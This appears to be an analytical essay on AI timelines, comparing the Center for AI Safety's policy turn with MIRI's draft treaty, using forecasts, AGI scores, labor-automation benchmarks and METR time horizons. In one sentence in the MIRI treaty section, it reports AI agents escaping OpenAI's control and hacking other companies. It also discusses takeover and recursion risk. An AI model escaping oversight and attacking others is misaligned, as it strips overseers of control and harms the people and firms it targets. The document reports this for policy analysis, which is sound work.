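California took 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to bring an AI safety law into force, and that law was weaker than the original bill. A campaigner who was sure in early 2024 that dangerous AI would arrive by the end of 2025 would have gained nothing from the effort except perhaps some practice, while one who expected it in 2028 would have gained at least two years of safety disclosures and incident reports.

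### Slower work in Washington

Federal law takes longer, partly because supporters of chip controls often depend on the annual defense bill, and a measure that misses it may have to wait another year. Negotiators removed the Gain AI Act, an earlier attempt to restrict chip sales, from the defense bill in 2025. Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House support. Senator Jim Banks, who championed the act, now backs the AI Overwatch Act.

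By December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI safety. The three chip bills were the closest to passage of any federal measures in line with the Action Fund's agenda. They deal with who gets powerful chips and the machines to make them, and none requires a company to test its models.

These delays may have changed what the Center's leaders want. When Hendrycks called for a pause on the largest training runs in November 2026, he complained that companies had blocked narrower technical rules for years. Anyone who had watched the Action Fund's first three years of work could have made the same complaint about lead time. A leader whose timeline had not changed since 2023 would have had three fewer years left by then and might well have wanted something more drastic.

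### When the whole portfolio makes sense

The next table gives a rough date for each measure. If dangerous AI arrived before that date, the measure would be too late to help. The dates assume that the chip bills become law in December 2026 with the June deadlines, and that work on new factories and chip features starts now.

| Measure | What has to happen first | Too late if dangerous AI arrives before |
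|---|---|---|
| Basic MAIM | Governments recognize the threat of sabotage | 2027, or later if they are slow to see it |
| SB 53 | Nothing, since it is in force | 2026 |
| Ban on Blackwell sales to China | The defense bill passes | 2027 |
| Basic chip security required by law | Commerce writes a rule | 2028 |
| Stronger chip security required by law | Commerce finishes a second assessment | 2031 at the slowest |
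| Security built into new chips | Engineers design it and owners replace old chips | 2030 to 2032 |
| New chip factories | Companies find money and build them | About 2031 |
| Verified MAIM | Rival states agree to inspections | Unknown, probably the 2030s |

This portfolio would also be less valuable if advanced AI arrived very late. MAIM and chip tracking both work best while training an advanced AI takes a huge number of chips in a few large datacenters. Hendrycks and colleagues foresee a "far future" in which AI development needs fewer resources and is less centralized, and they suggest that inspections by AI systems could help then. By 2050, today's chips will be out of use and today's deadlines will no longer matter. A leader confident that advanced AI was that far off would do better to train experts and build lasting institutions than to hurry a firmware rule through Congress.

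The portfolio as a whole makes the most sense if dangerous AI arrives between about 2028 and the late 2030s. The early date is firmer because it follows from legal deadlines and construction times, while the late date depends on when AI development will stop needing large datacenters, which nobody knows. The early date would have looked about the same when the strategy paper came out in March 2025. The chip bill that followed two months later was meant to provide basic protection within six months of becoming law and stronger protection within three years.

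This range is too wide to rule out much. It suggests that the Center's leaders weren't certain in 2025 that dangerous AI would arrive by 2027, because they would then have had no reason to ask for chip factories. It also suggests, more weakly, that they weren't certain it was many decades away.

Most people are not certain of any date, and for them the portfolio may be a hedge. Basic deterrence and a sales ban could help if dangerous AI comes early, and factories and verified agreements could help if it comes late. A measure can be worth supporting even if it is unlikely to arrive in time, especially if it is cheap. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to cost the government only about $12 million through 2031. In the constant-rate model of lead times, someone whose mean wait for dangerous AI is only four years would still give a four-year project a 37% chance of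 taking effect first. A leader with that timeline and one with a mean wait of fifteen years could both support every measure in the table, though they would probably disagree about which to work on first.

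## When the Center's leaders expect dangerous AI

The lead times of the Center's proposals are consistent with dangerous AI arriving within a range of about ten years. Forecasts from the Center's leaders could narrow that range, but the leaders have published very few. Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center, has given probabilities that AGI will arrive by particular dates. Hendrycks has estimated the chance of a catastrophe several times, but he does not seem to have publicly named a year for AGI, an intelligence recursion or superintelligence.

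### Adam Khoja's forecast

In October 2025, Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release an AGI to the public by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He defined AGI as a model that scores at least 95% on a scale that he, Hendrycks and 31 other researchers had just proposed.

The forecast is in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), an essay with a disclaimer that the opinions are Khoja's own. Khoja and Hiscott drafted it with "substantial input" from Hendrycks. He had a chance to object to the numbers, so he probably found them reasonable, but he is not a listed author and might have chosen different ones.

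Khoja's two figures imply a 60% chance that AGI will arrive in 2029 or 2030 if it has not arrived by the end of 2028. With a constant arrival rate, a 50% chance by the end of 2028 would grow to only about 68% by the end of 2030. Khoja evidently thinks AGI becomes more likely each year as researchers close the remaining gaps. He leaves a 20% chance that it will not have arrived by the end of 2030.

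In a later, undated note on a repost of Khoja and Hiscott's essay, he repeated the forecast and wrote that the latest models made him "more confident" in it. But he kept both dates and both probabilities, so the note is not evidence that his timeline has shortened.

### How the AGI Score works

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures how close an AI model comes to the abilities of a well-educated adult. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which is based on more than a century of research with ability tests, and scores models on ten broad abilities, each worth up to ten points. The table shows the scores for two OpenAI models.

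| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Recalling stored knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

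Each ability has narrower parts. In vision, for example, perception is worth four points, generating images and short videos three, visual reasoning two, and scanning a complex scene one. GPT-5 earned two points for perception and two for generation.

Hendrycks and his co-authors define the scale by tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a model on those tasks with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for companies to raise a score by training on the answers, but two graders may disagree about whether a model has reached 95%.

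Khoja's threshold is demanding because a model can reach 95% only by earning at least half the points for every ability. Without long-term memory storage, it could score at most 90%. His forecast therefore implies at least a 50% chance that by the end of 2028 researchers will have made great progress on long-term memory storage, for which both models scored zero.

The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that pace, a model would reach 95% around September 2028, close to Khoja's median. But two scores are a poor basis for a trend, and none of the increase came from memory storage.

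As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's web page. Without newer scores, it is hard to tell whether progress since October 2025 has been faster or slower than Khoja expected.

An AI's AGI Score also doesn't measure how dangerous it is. The definition paper describes AI that can engineer a pandemic, attack critical infrastructure, or start an intelligence recursion by carrying out all of AI research without human input. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that some of these could arrive before AGI. A model that can't process audio would lose ten points, but this would hardly limit its ability to do AI research. Khoja's dates therefore can't be used as a forecast of a recursion, which could come earlier or later.

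### The remaining bottlenecks

Khoja and Hiscott sorted the advances still needed for AGI into three sizes. The smallest is the steady improvement that comes from ordinary research and engineering. Next is a "standard breakthrough", comparable to OpenAI's 2024 release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The largest is a paradigm shift, comparable to the invention of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. They concluded that one standard breakthrough and a lot of ordinary work would probably be enough to reach AGI.

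They expected the breakthrough to come in continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience. A model stops learning after training and starts each session with no memory of the last one. Developers partly compensate by giving it very long inputs, such as an entire codebase, but Khoja and Hiscott thought this impractical for work that lasts weeks or months. They called continual learning the most uncertain of the gaps.

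To Khoja and Hiscott, the other gaps looked more like ordinary engineering problems. In the Center's comparison, GPT-4o scored 43.8% on part of a spatial reasoning test, and GPT-5, released 15 months later, scored 70.8%. People average 88.9%. GPT-5 gave false answers to over 30% of questions on a factual recall test, but Anthropic's models did so much less often, which suggested that developers could fix the problem. The evidence was weaker for intuitive physics. The best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible, and Khoja and Hiscott mainly hoped that general progress would help.

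This is a reasonable argument for expecting AGI within several years, but most of the uncertainty is in continual learning. Models have always scored zero on it, so there is no trend to extrapolate. If the needed breakthrough took ten years, Khoja's forecast would be badly wrong even if every other gap closed on schedule.

### What Hendrycks has said about dates

Hendrycks came closest to giving a date in a podcast interview in March 2025, the month the strategy paper came out. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), he said that AGI could arrive "in the next few years" while describing what Eric Schmidt calls the "San Francisco school", people who think that very powerful AI and mass automation may come this decade. Hendrycks clearly sympathized with this school and expected more officials to join it.

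But "could" is compatible with very different timelines, since someone might have said it whether they gave AGI a 10% or a 70% chance of arriving by 2028.

Hendrycks may avoid naming a year because he finds AGI too vague a milestone. He told Frazier that it is often more useful to ask when AI will have a specific dangerous skill, such as expertise in virology or the ability to carry out cyberattacks. He said AI is so uneven in its abilities that it might be doing most of the work on published mathematics papers before he has a robot that can fold his laundry.

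He also said that a recursion might produce superintelligence in perhaps a year, to illustrate how fast the last stage could go. He did not say when that stage might begin.

His other public statements are no more specific. The Washington Times (2025) reported his warning that superintelligence could upset the military balance, but gave no date. The October 2025 definition paper calls an AGI Score of 100% "unlikely in the next year", but this very cautious statement may be only what all 33 authors could accept. They include Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims that AGI is near.

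In 2026 the Center's public engagement team wrote that experts agree AI will transform the economy "in the near term" (Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*). This suggests the Center wants the public to think the danger is close. The team doesn't define "near term", and job losses are a different milestone from humans losing control of AI.

### His estimates of catastrophe

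Hendrycks has been much more willing to estimate the chance of human extinction or a similarly terrible outcome, which AI researchers often call "p(doom)". The table gives his estimates.

| Date | Estimate | Odds of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, as he recalled it in 2023 | About 20% | 1 to 4 |
| 2023 | Above 80% | More than 4 to 1 |
| March 2025 | About 50% | 1 to 1 |

The first two figures come from a quotation in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the danger of superintelligence. He gave the third in the podcast with Frazier, where he also said he had been at around 80% "some years ago".

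The odds he gave for catastrophe rose at least sixteenfold between 2021 and 2023, then fell to a quarter of their 2023 level or less by 2025. Even if he chose these numbers casually, he had become far more worried by 2023.

It is harder to say what worried him. A person might raise this estimate because AI is coming sooner, because alignment looks harder, or because companies and governments seem less likely to act sensibly. The website itself criticizes the practice for a similar reason, since someone who thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe and someone who thinks it can but won't would both give a high number.

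Competition is the most likely explanation for Hendrycks's estimate of the risk. In 2023 he told TIME that an arms race between states would carry an 80% chance of catastrophe. If his overall estimate was also about 80%, he must have thought either that a race was nearly certain or that AI was about as dangerous without one. The first view fits his other writing much better.

The fall to 50% also seems to have had more to do with politics than with alignment. When Frazier asked whether he was sleeping better, Hendrycks replied that "there's more of a strategy now" and then gave the new estimate. He had just published that strategy, so he had reason to sound encouraged. But if he meant what he said, he thought a plan for governments had made the world considerably safer.

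Later in the interview, he said he expected most of the reduction in risk to come from relations between the United States, China and Russia. He dismissed AI companies' safety papers and blog posts as "performative" and said they "don't actually make much of a difference". He thought competition constrained companies too much for them to behave very differently, whoever ran them.

This is among the clearest public evidence that Hendrycks thought state strategy would do more good than at least some technical research, but he wasn't calling alignment technically hopeless. In the same interview he said that safeguards for chatbots were fairly easy to add, and that anyone who found them a serious burden on competitiveness probably didn't know what they were doing. His complaint was about companies' incentives, though he expected AI agents to create a harder tradeoff between safety and speed.

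### The Center's measurements of remote work

The Center has produced its own evidence on the pace of AI. The Remote Labor Index, which it developed with Scale AI, tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects from start to finish. Its 240 projects cover 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, and took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare each result with the professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they consider the AI's work at least as good.

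When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reports a rate of 1.7% for GPT-5, which is about four projects. GPT-5 could therefore do almost none of this work, despite its AGI Score of 57%. The two results are compatible because the AGI Score tests general abilities and leaves out specialized professional skills. It would be misleading to read 57% as meaning that AI could do about half of human work.

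Nine months later, the rate was much higher. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these results:

| System | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at release, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a slightly higher figure for the best result, 16.1%, when it covered the findings that July. Anthropic has released newer models since then, so the current rate may well be higher.

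Better models account for much, but not all, of this sixfold increase. For the newest tests, the Center gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a graphics processor. A second AI also criticized the agent's work so that the agent could revise it. These changes helped, so the older scores probably understate what the older models could have done. Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same coding tool. Its budget was $150 per project, compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, mainly because its output costs more.

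The Center was careful not to exaggerate the results. An automated judge it built gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, almost three times the human judges' figure, partly because checking a project properly requires the same software skills that agents lack. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but its actual 3D model was malformed, which a judge could notice only by opening the model.

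The same results cast doubt on a popular way of forecasting AI. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures software tasks by how long they take people and tracks the length of task that AI can complete. That length has recently been doubling about every four months, and some forecasters extend the trend to predict when AI will take over longer jobs. But the Center found that on remote work as a whole, AI agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that took people longer, and they could not yet do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. Its researchers therefore concluded that the method does not work for this kind of data.

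Even a very high automation rate would not mean that AI could replace freelancers completely. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike much of what people do at work. Epoch AI, where they did this research, has since tested AI on its own staff's work, which requires more context. The two best models earned an average of 65% of the available credit, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In an earlier, smaller trial at Epoch, AI failed every task. The 65% isn't comparable with the Center's 15.8%, because Epoch gives partial credit and the Center counts only projects that match professional work.

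The Remote Labor Index is good evidence that AI was improving very quickly by mid-2026, and the Center's leaders clearly knew this. But it doesn't show when AGI will arrive, because extending the trend would take the rate past 100% in about nine months, which is impossible, and the last projects may be much harder than the first.

### How these views compare with outside forecasts

Khoja made his forecast when many people were losing confidence in rapid progress. That month Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that AGI was about a decade away. The mood changed in December 2025, after programmers discovered that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete substantial projects with little help. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin recalls that he was then preparing a video about why experts' timelines were getting longer.

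Wiblin attributes the improvement to more data and computing power, and says he saw no progress on continual learning. This is a problem for Khoja and Hiscott's account of what was missing, because agents became far more useful without continual learning. It may still be necessary for AGI as they define it, but AI that can do dangerous things, including automating AI research, might therefore arrive before any model reaches an AGI Score of 95%.

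Forecasts have since shortened further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the contributors from the AI Futures Project wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress by a substantial amount. Before this update, even the contributor with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance of such AI arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

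| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | March 2025 | AGI | Possible within a few years |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | About a decade away |
| Khoja | October 2025 | AGI Score of at least 95% | 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 |
| Toby Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | Median of 2038 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
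| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

Khoja's timeline for AI that matches a well-educated adult was short by the standards of October 2025, but the AI Futures Project's is now shorter. It gives roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts, a more demanding milestone, a year before Khoja's date. Ord's median is ten years later than Khoja's, though for a different milestone.

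Khoja's median is near the early end of the range in which the Center's policy proposals make the most sense. Someone with his forecast could support all of them but would want them adopted quickly, especially the chip rules, which might not take full effect until the end of 2030.

### Whether timelines shortened before the turn

If shorter timelines caused the Center's turn to state strategy, its leaders' timelines must have shortened before the turn. Khoja's forecast can't show whether they did, because he made it more than two years after the Center for AI Safety Action Fund was founded and seven months after the strategy paper. He does not appear to have published an earlier forecast for comparison.

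The best evidence is Hendrycks's explanation to Frazier of why he and his co-authors published the strategy when they did. He gave two main reasons. The first was that reasoning models were improving so fast that AI might become a major public issue by mid-2025, and he wanted a plan to be "lying around" when officials needed one. The second was that China had nearly caught up with the United States, which undermined a rival proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence first.

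So faster progress probably affected when the strategy paper came out. But reasoning models can't be why the Center first went into politics. OpenAI released its first one in September 2024, more than a year after the Action Fund was formed and in the same month that Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

Hendrycks's estimates of the chance of catastrophe go back further and fit that earlier decision better. He became much more worried between 2021 and 2023, and the Action Fund began in July 2023. His worry may have come first, and shorter timelines may have contributed to it, since ChatGPT appeared during those two years. But in the quotation he did not explain the increase, and his other statements from 2023 are mostly about competition. His estimate had fallen by March 2025, when he was putting more effort into state strategy than before, so growing despair is a poor explanation for the strategy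 paper.

The Center also kept working on deterrence and chip controls during 2025, even as other people's timelines grew longer. This doesn't rule out short timelines as a motive, because Khoja's forecast suggests that at least one of the Center's researchers never came to doubt them.

The November 2026 call for a pause did come after events that could have shortened the Center's timelines. AI agents had improved dramatically over the previous year, the Center had measured some of that improvement itself, and outside forecasters had just moved their predicted dates earlier. Hendrycks might well have shortened his own timeline too, but the reasons he gave were that companies had blocked milder rules and that voters were ready for stronger ones.

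## Why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved away from alignment research

The leaders of the Center for AI Safety have only partly explained their turn to state strategy, so much of what anyone says about their beliefs is inference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, made a similar turn and published its reasons at length. Observers can therefore check whether they would have inferred MIRI's beliefs correctly from its actions alone.

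Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky soon decided that this was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. For most of the next two decades it tried to solve the technical problem or to recruit people who might.

### What MIRI's leaders said about alignment

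In a January strategy update (MIRI, 2024), MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that alignment researchers were "very unlikely" to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. In his view, people know far less about aligning smarter-than-human AI than they need to, and most researchers work on side issues or assume the hardest parts away. He included MIRI in this criticism, and Nate Soares, now its president, had written in December 2020 that a research program begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

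Yet MIRI spent the two years after 2020 looking for better plans rather than going into politics. Its leaders still had much more hope in a technical solution than in a treaty, which they thought would be very hard to pass and enforce. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), they then became more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and more hopeful about agreements between governments.

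The new hope came from the public reaction to AI in 2023. Bourgon cited the warm reception of Yudkowsky's TIME article, a Senate forum that opened with a question about the probability of doom, and the one-sentence statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety had organized. The Center therefore helped persuade MIRI that politics was worth trying. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but found every other plan he knew of even less promising.

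MIRI's leaders had held a version of their pessimism about alignment for more than two years before they turned to politics, so pessimism alone was not enough to move them. They also needed to believe that governments might listen.

But the pessimism did matter. In the discussion below the update, someone writing as a member of MIRI said they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that alignment won't be solved in time. The comment is useful because you can rarely tell from someone's choice of projects what they would do if their beliefs were different. However, it is only one person's view, and MIRI's staff did not all agree with one another.

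### Difficulty and dates

MIRI's leaders have also said separately how hard they think alignment is and when they expect dangerous AI.

In the fall of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on when AGI would arrive. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, with one researcher answering 52. Bourgon stressed the uncertainty, writing that AGI might be only a few years away and no longer seemed likely to take more than 30.

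A median of 9 years from late 2023 is late 2032. Two years later, Adam Khoja of the Center gave a median of 2028, so MIRI did not have an unusually short timeline when it declared alignment research too slow. The two forecasts use different definitions of AGI, and many people's timelines changed between them, but a difference in dates poorly explains why MIRI gave up on alignment research and the Center did not.

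Under the constant-rate model, much of MIRI's pessimism must come from the difficulty of alignment. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 10% chance that alignment comes first. A median wait of 9 years for dangerous AI corresponds to a mean wait of 13 years, so the mean wait for alignment would have to be about 117 years. If the mean wait for dangerous AI doubled, the chance that alignment came first would still be only 18%. Someone with these beliefs would expect little benefit from a short pause. MIRI accordingly wants governments to stop frontier development "for a very long time".

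AI timelines did have some influence on the move. Bourgon wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that people could build a world-destroying AI with few or no new ideas.

Others at MIRI drew different conclusions about research. Yudkowsky and Soares thought humans should find ways to make people smarter before attempting alignment. Their colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new priorities because she thought research was MIRI's greater strength beyond the short term. She expected more from influencing decision makers at AI companies than from major regulation in the next one to three years.

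One reader of the update objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Shared assumptions can mislead a field for a long time. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance thought to carry light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. The objection is a good reason to be less certain that alignment will take a century, but it isn't evidence that a breakthrough is close.

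MIRI's leaders have since become more emphatic. MIRI (2024) wrote in December that an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research. In a later overview, MIRI put the chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response above 90%. It was much less confident about timing. It would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be only "moderately surprised" if such AI were still two decades away.

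The overview attributes the pessimism mainly to how developers make AI. They train a system until it behaves well, but have no method for giving it a particular goal or checking which goal it has. Natural selection similarly favored people who had many descendants, but produced people who like junk food. Developers also couldn't rely on trial and error, because a superintelligence might kill everyone the first time it failed. Hendrycks and his co-authors make much the same argument about a full-speed intelligence recursion, but MIRI's applies to any superintelligence built with current methods, however slowly.

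Yudkowsky and Soares made this argument to a wide audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller published in September 2025. The title describes what they expect if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding. Their prediction has no date, so a reader who expected superintelligence in 2060 could accept it, as long as the methods had not improved by then. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) still called this the most likely outcome.

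### What MIRI cut and what it started

MIRI largely replaced its alignment research with other work. According to a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), it spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, and about $7.1 million in 2025. Its budget did not grow enough to pay for the new work as well as the research.

In 2024 MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team, which did theoretical research on how goal-directed systems reason and act. A reader commenting on the June newsletter from MIRI (2024) wrote that they had opposed the decision at first, but then concluded that the team would be better off outside "an org which was not hopeful about their work". By the end of 2025, MIRI supported only "a small amount" of in-house alignment research. Its median budget for 2026 included $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, mostly on governance.

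The new work has two main parts. A communications team of about seven people, including Yudkowsky and Soares, tries to convince the public and policymakers that superintelligence would be lethal. The Technical Governance Team studies how governments could monitor AI chips and verify a halt. This work is technical, but it isn't alignment research. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that the team had six new papers for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference.

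MIRI also began advertising to the public in November 2026. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) welcomed the campaign but complained that its video does not define superintelligence or explain why it would be dangerous.

### The proposed halt

In November 2025, four members of the governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It proposes that the United States and China stop the most dangerous AI development and that other countries join them later. The second author, David Abecassis, is the MAIM critic to whom Hendrycks and Khoja replied.

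The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 computing operations and require monitoring above 10^22, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). That limit is one hundredth of the threshold in SB 1047. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the computation the treaty would allow.

Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a monitored site. The rule would cover the Center's own cluster of 80 older chips, which is about as powerful as 25 H100s. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about 18 days to reach the threshold for monitoring and five years to reach the threshold for the ban. Someone might try to go faster by linking many small clusters, so the treaty would also restrict research on distributed training. It would similarly restrict research on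 more efficient chips and on algorithms that need much less computing power.

### Whether anyone could enforce it

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the Center's paper, rejected a voluntary moratorium because states could not trust their rivals to stop, and militaries would want the capabilities that would trigger the moratorium.

MIRI proposes to address the problem of trust by monitoring hardware, because chips are much harder to hide than software. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Inspectors would monitor the factories, track each chip sale and watch how owners use large clusters. If inspectors could not verify what a site's chips were doing, the site would have to close. Governments could also request inspections at short notice, protect whistleblowers and use their own spies.

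A government accused of cheating would have five days to respond. Other members could then impose sanctions, freeze assets or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could carry out narrow cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities. They would have to explain their reasons publicly and stop once the dangerous work stopped. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but would have to cooperate while the others made sure it could not build superintelligence afterward.

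This is a serious answer to the objection about trust, but either the United States or China could presumably block a short-notice inspection of its own sites, because the council that approves these inspections would be run by the two countries by unanimous consent. The other country would then have to rely on its spies, sanctions and finally sabotage. Between the two countries that matter most, the treaty would ultimately depend on much the same threat of sabotage as MAIM.

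MIRI's answer to the objection about militaries is weaker. Its plan works only if governments come to fear superintelligence more than they want it. Abecassis compares the treaty to the defensive alliances that former enemies have sometimes formed against an urgent common threat. In the July 2026 version of the treaty, Scher and colleagues say that it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that the political will does not yet exist. They also warn that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective.

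Political will may be growing. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe how AI agents escaped from OpenAI's control in the spring and were hacking other companies by July. That autumn MIRI noted that chief executives of AI companies and more than a thousand employees had called for a potential slowdown. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole treaty at once. It suggests that the United States and China begin by tracking their chips and promising not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then warn each other of major training runs and test ways to verify limits.

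The Center's strategy paper rejects a voluntary moratorium, while MIRI proposes a binding one, so the two organizations disagree less on this than they first appear to. Like MIRI, Hendrycks and Khoja eventually want inspections, but they would rely on the threat of sabotage until then. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a world relying on such threats would face an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

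### How far the Center resembles MIRI

The table compares what each organization asked of governments in 2025.

| | MIRI's draft treaty | The Center's strategy paper |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI development | Ban large training runs | Continue, but deter any bid for dominance |
| AI chips | Move them to monitored sites | Track them and keep them from smugglers and rogue actors |
| Main restraint on rivals | Inspections and sanctions, with force as a last resort | The expectation of sabotage |
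| What must happen first | A deal between the United States and China | Governments recognize the threat of sabotage |
| When superintelligence could follow | Once people know how to build it safely | Once states can supervise a slow recursion |

Unlike MIRI's leaders, the Center's leaders have not declared that alignment research is unlikely to succeed in time. The strategy paper is pessimistic about controlling a recursion but fairly positive about controlling single systems. The Center's leaders could still share MIRI's view and be withholding it for tactical reasons. In its communications plan, MIRI (2024) claimed that many people at more pragmatic organizations privately agree with it but give the public a "watered-down version", though it did not name the Center.

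The Center for AI Safety does take MIRI's argument seriously. Its *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters* offers a summary of the book and lists it among key works on AI risk. But an organization can recommend a book without accepting its conclusion, and the same list includes the Center's own textbook on AI safety.

Records of technical work are easier to compare because they do not depend on what anyone admits. MIRI cut alignment research to a small share of a fairly steady budget. The Center took up politics without publishing fewer technical papers. The closest it came to MIRI's cuts was limiting outside use of its compute cluster, which it may have done for other reasons.

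MIRI let go of an alignment team, shifted its money to advocacy and asked for a very long halt. From these actions alone, an observer could have correctly guessed that its leaders no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. The same inference is much weaker for the Center, which had done none of these things when it published its strategy paper. Hendrycks's later call for an indefinite pause brought him much closer to MIRI's policy, but he gave political reasons for it, whereas MIRI's leaders had said plainly that they did not expect alignment to be solved in time.

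## What organizations that stayed with technical research expect

Short timelines and doubts about alignment are common among people who still do technical research. If either belief were enough to move an organization into politics, many of these people should have moved too. This section compares the Center for AI Safety with five nonprofits that mainly study or test AI systems: METR, Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center, Apollo Research and FAR.AI. The forecasts below are the personal views of individual staff members.

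### How METR measures progress

METR is best known for the 50% time horizon, a measure that many forecasters rely on. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. This length indicates how hard the task is, but it is a poor guide to how long the AI takes, since agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

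P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most jobs. Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours at 50% reliability and 3 hours at 80%. If the logistic curve through those two points (b ≈ 0.83) held at higher reliability, the model would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of about 68 minutes or less, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 4 minutes or less. Retrying doesn't always help. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks near that length and failed on every attempt at another third.

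The people who set the human times were also new to the code they worked on. Wiblin points out that someone who knew the code well might need only a tenth of the time in some cases, which would make the AI look much less impressive.

By early 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's test to measure precisely. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. That month Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. By early March its successor had reached about 12, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the prediction much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from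 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true improvement could have been tiny or more than tenfold.

The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. A systematic error in those task times could still make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

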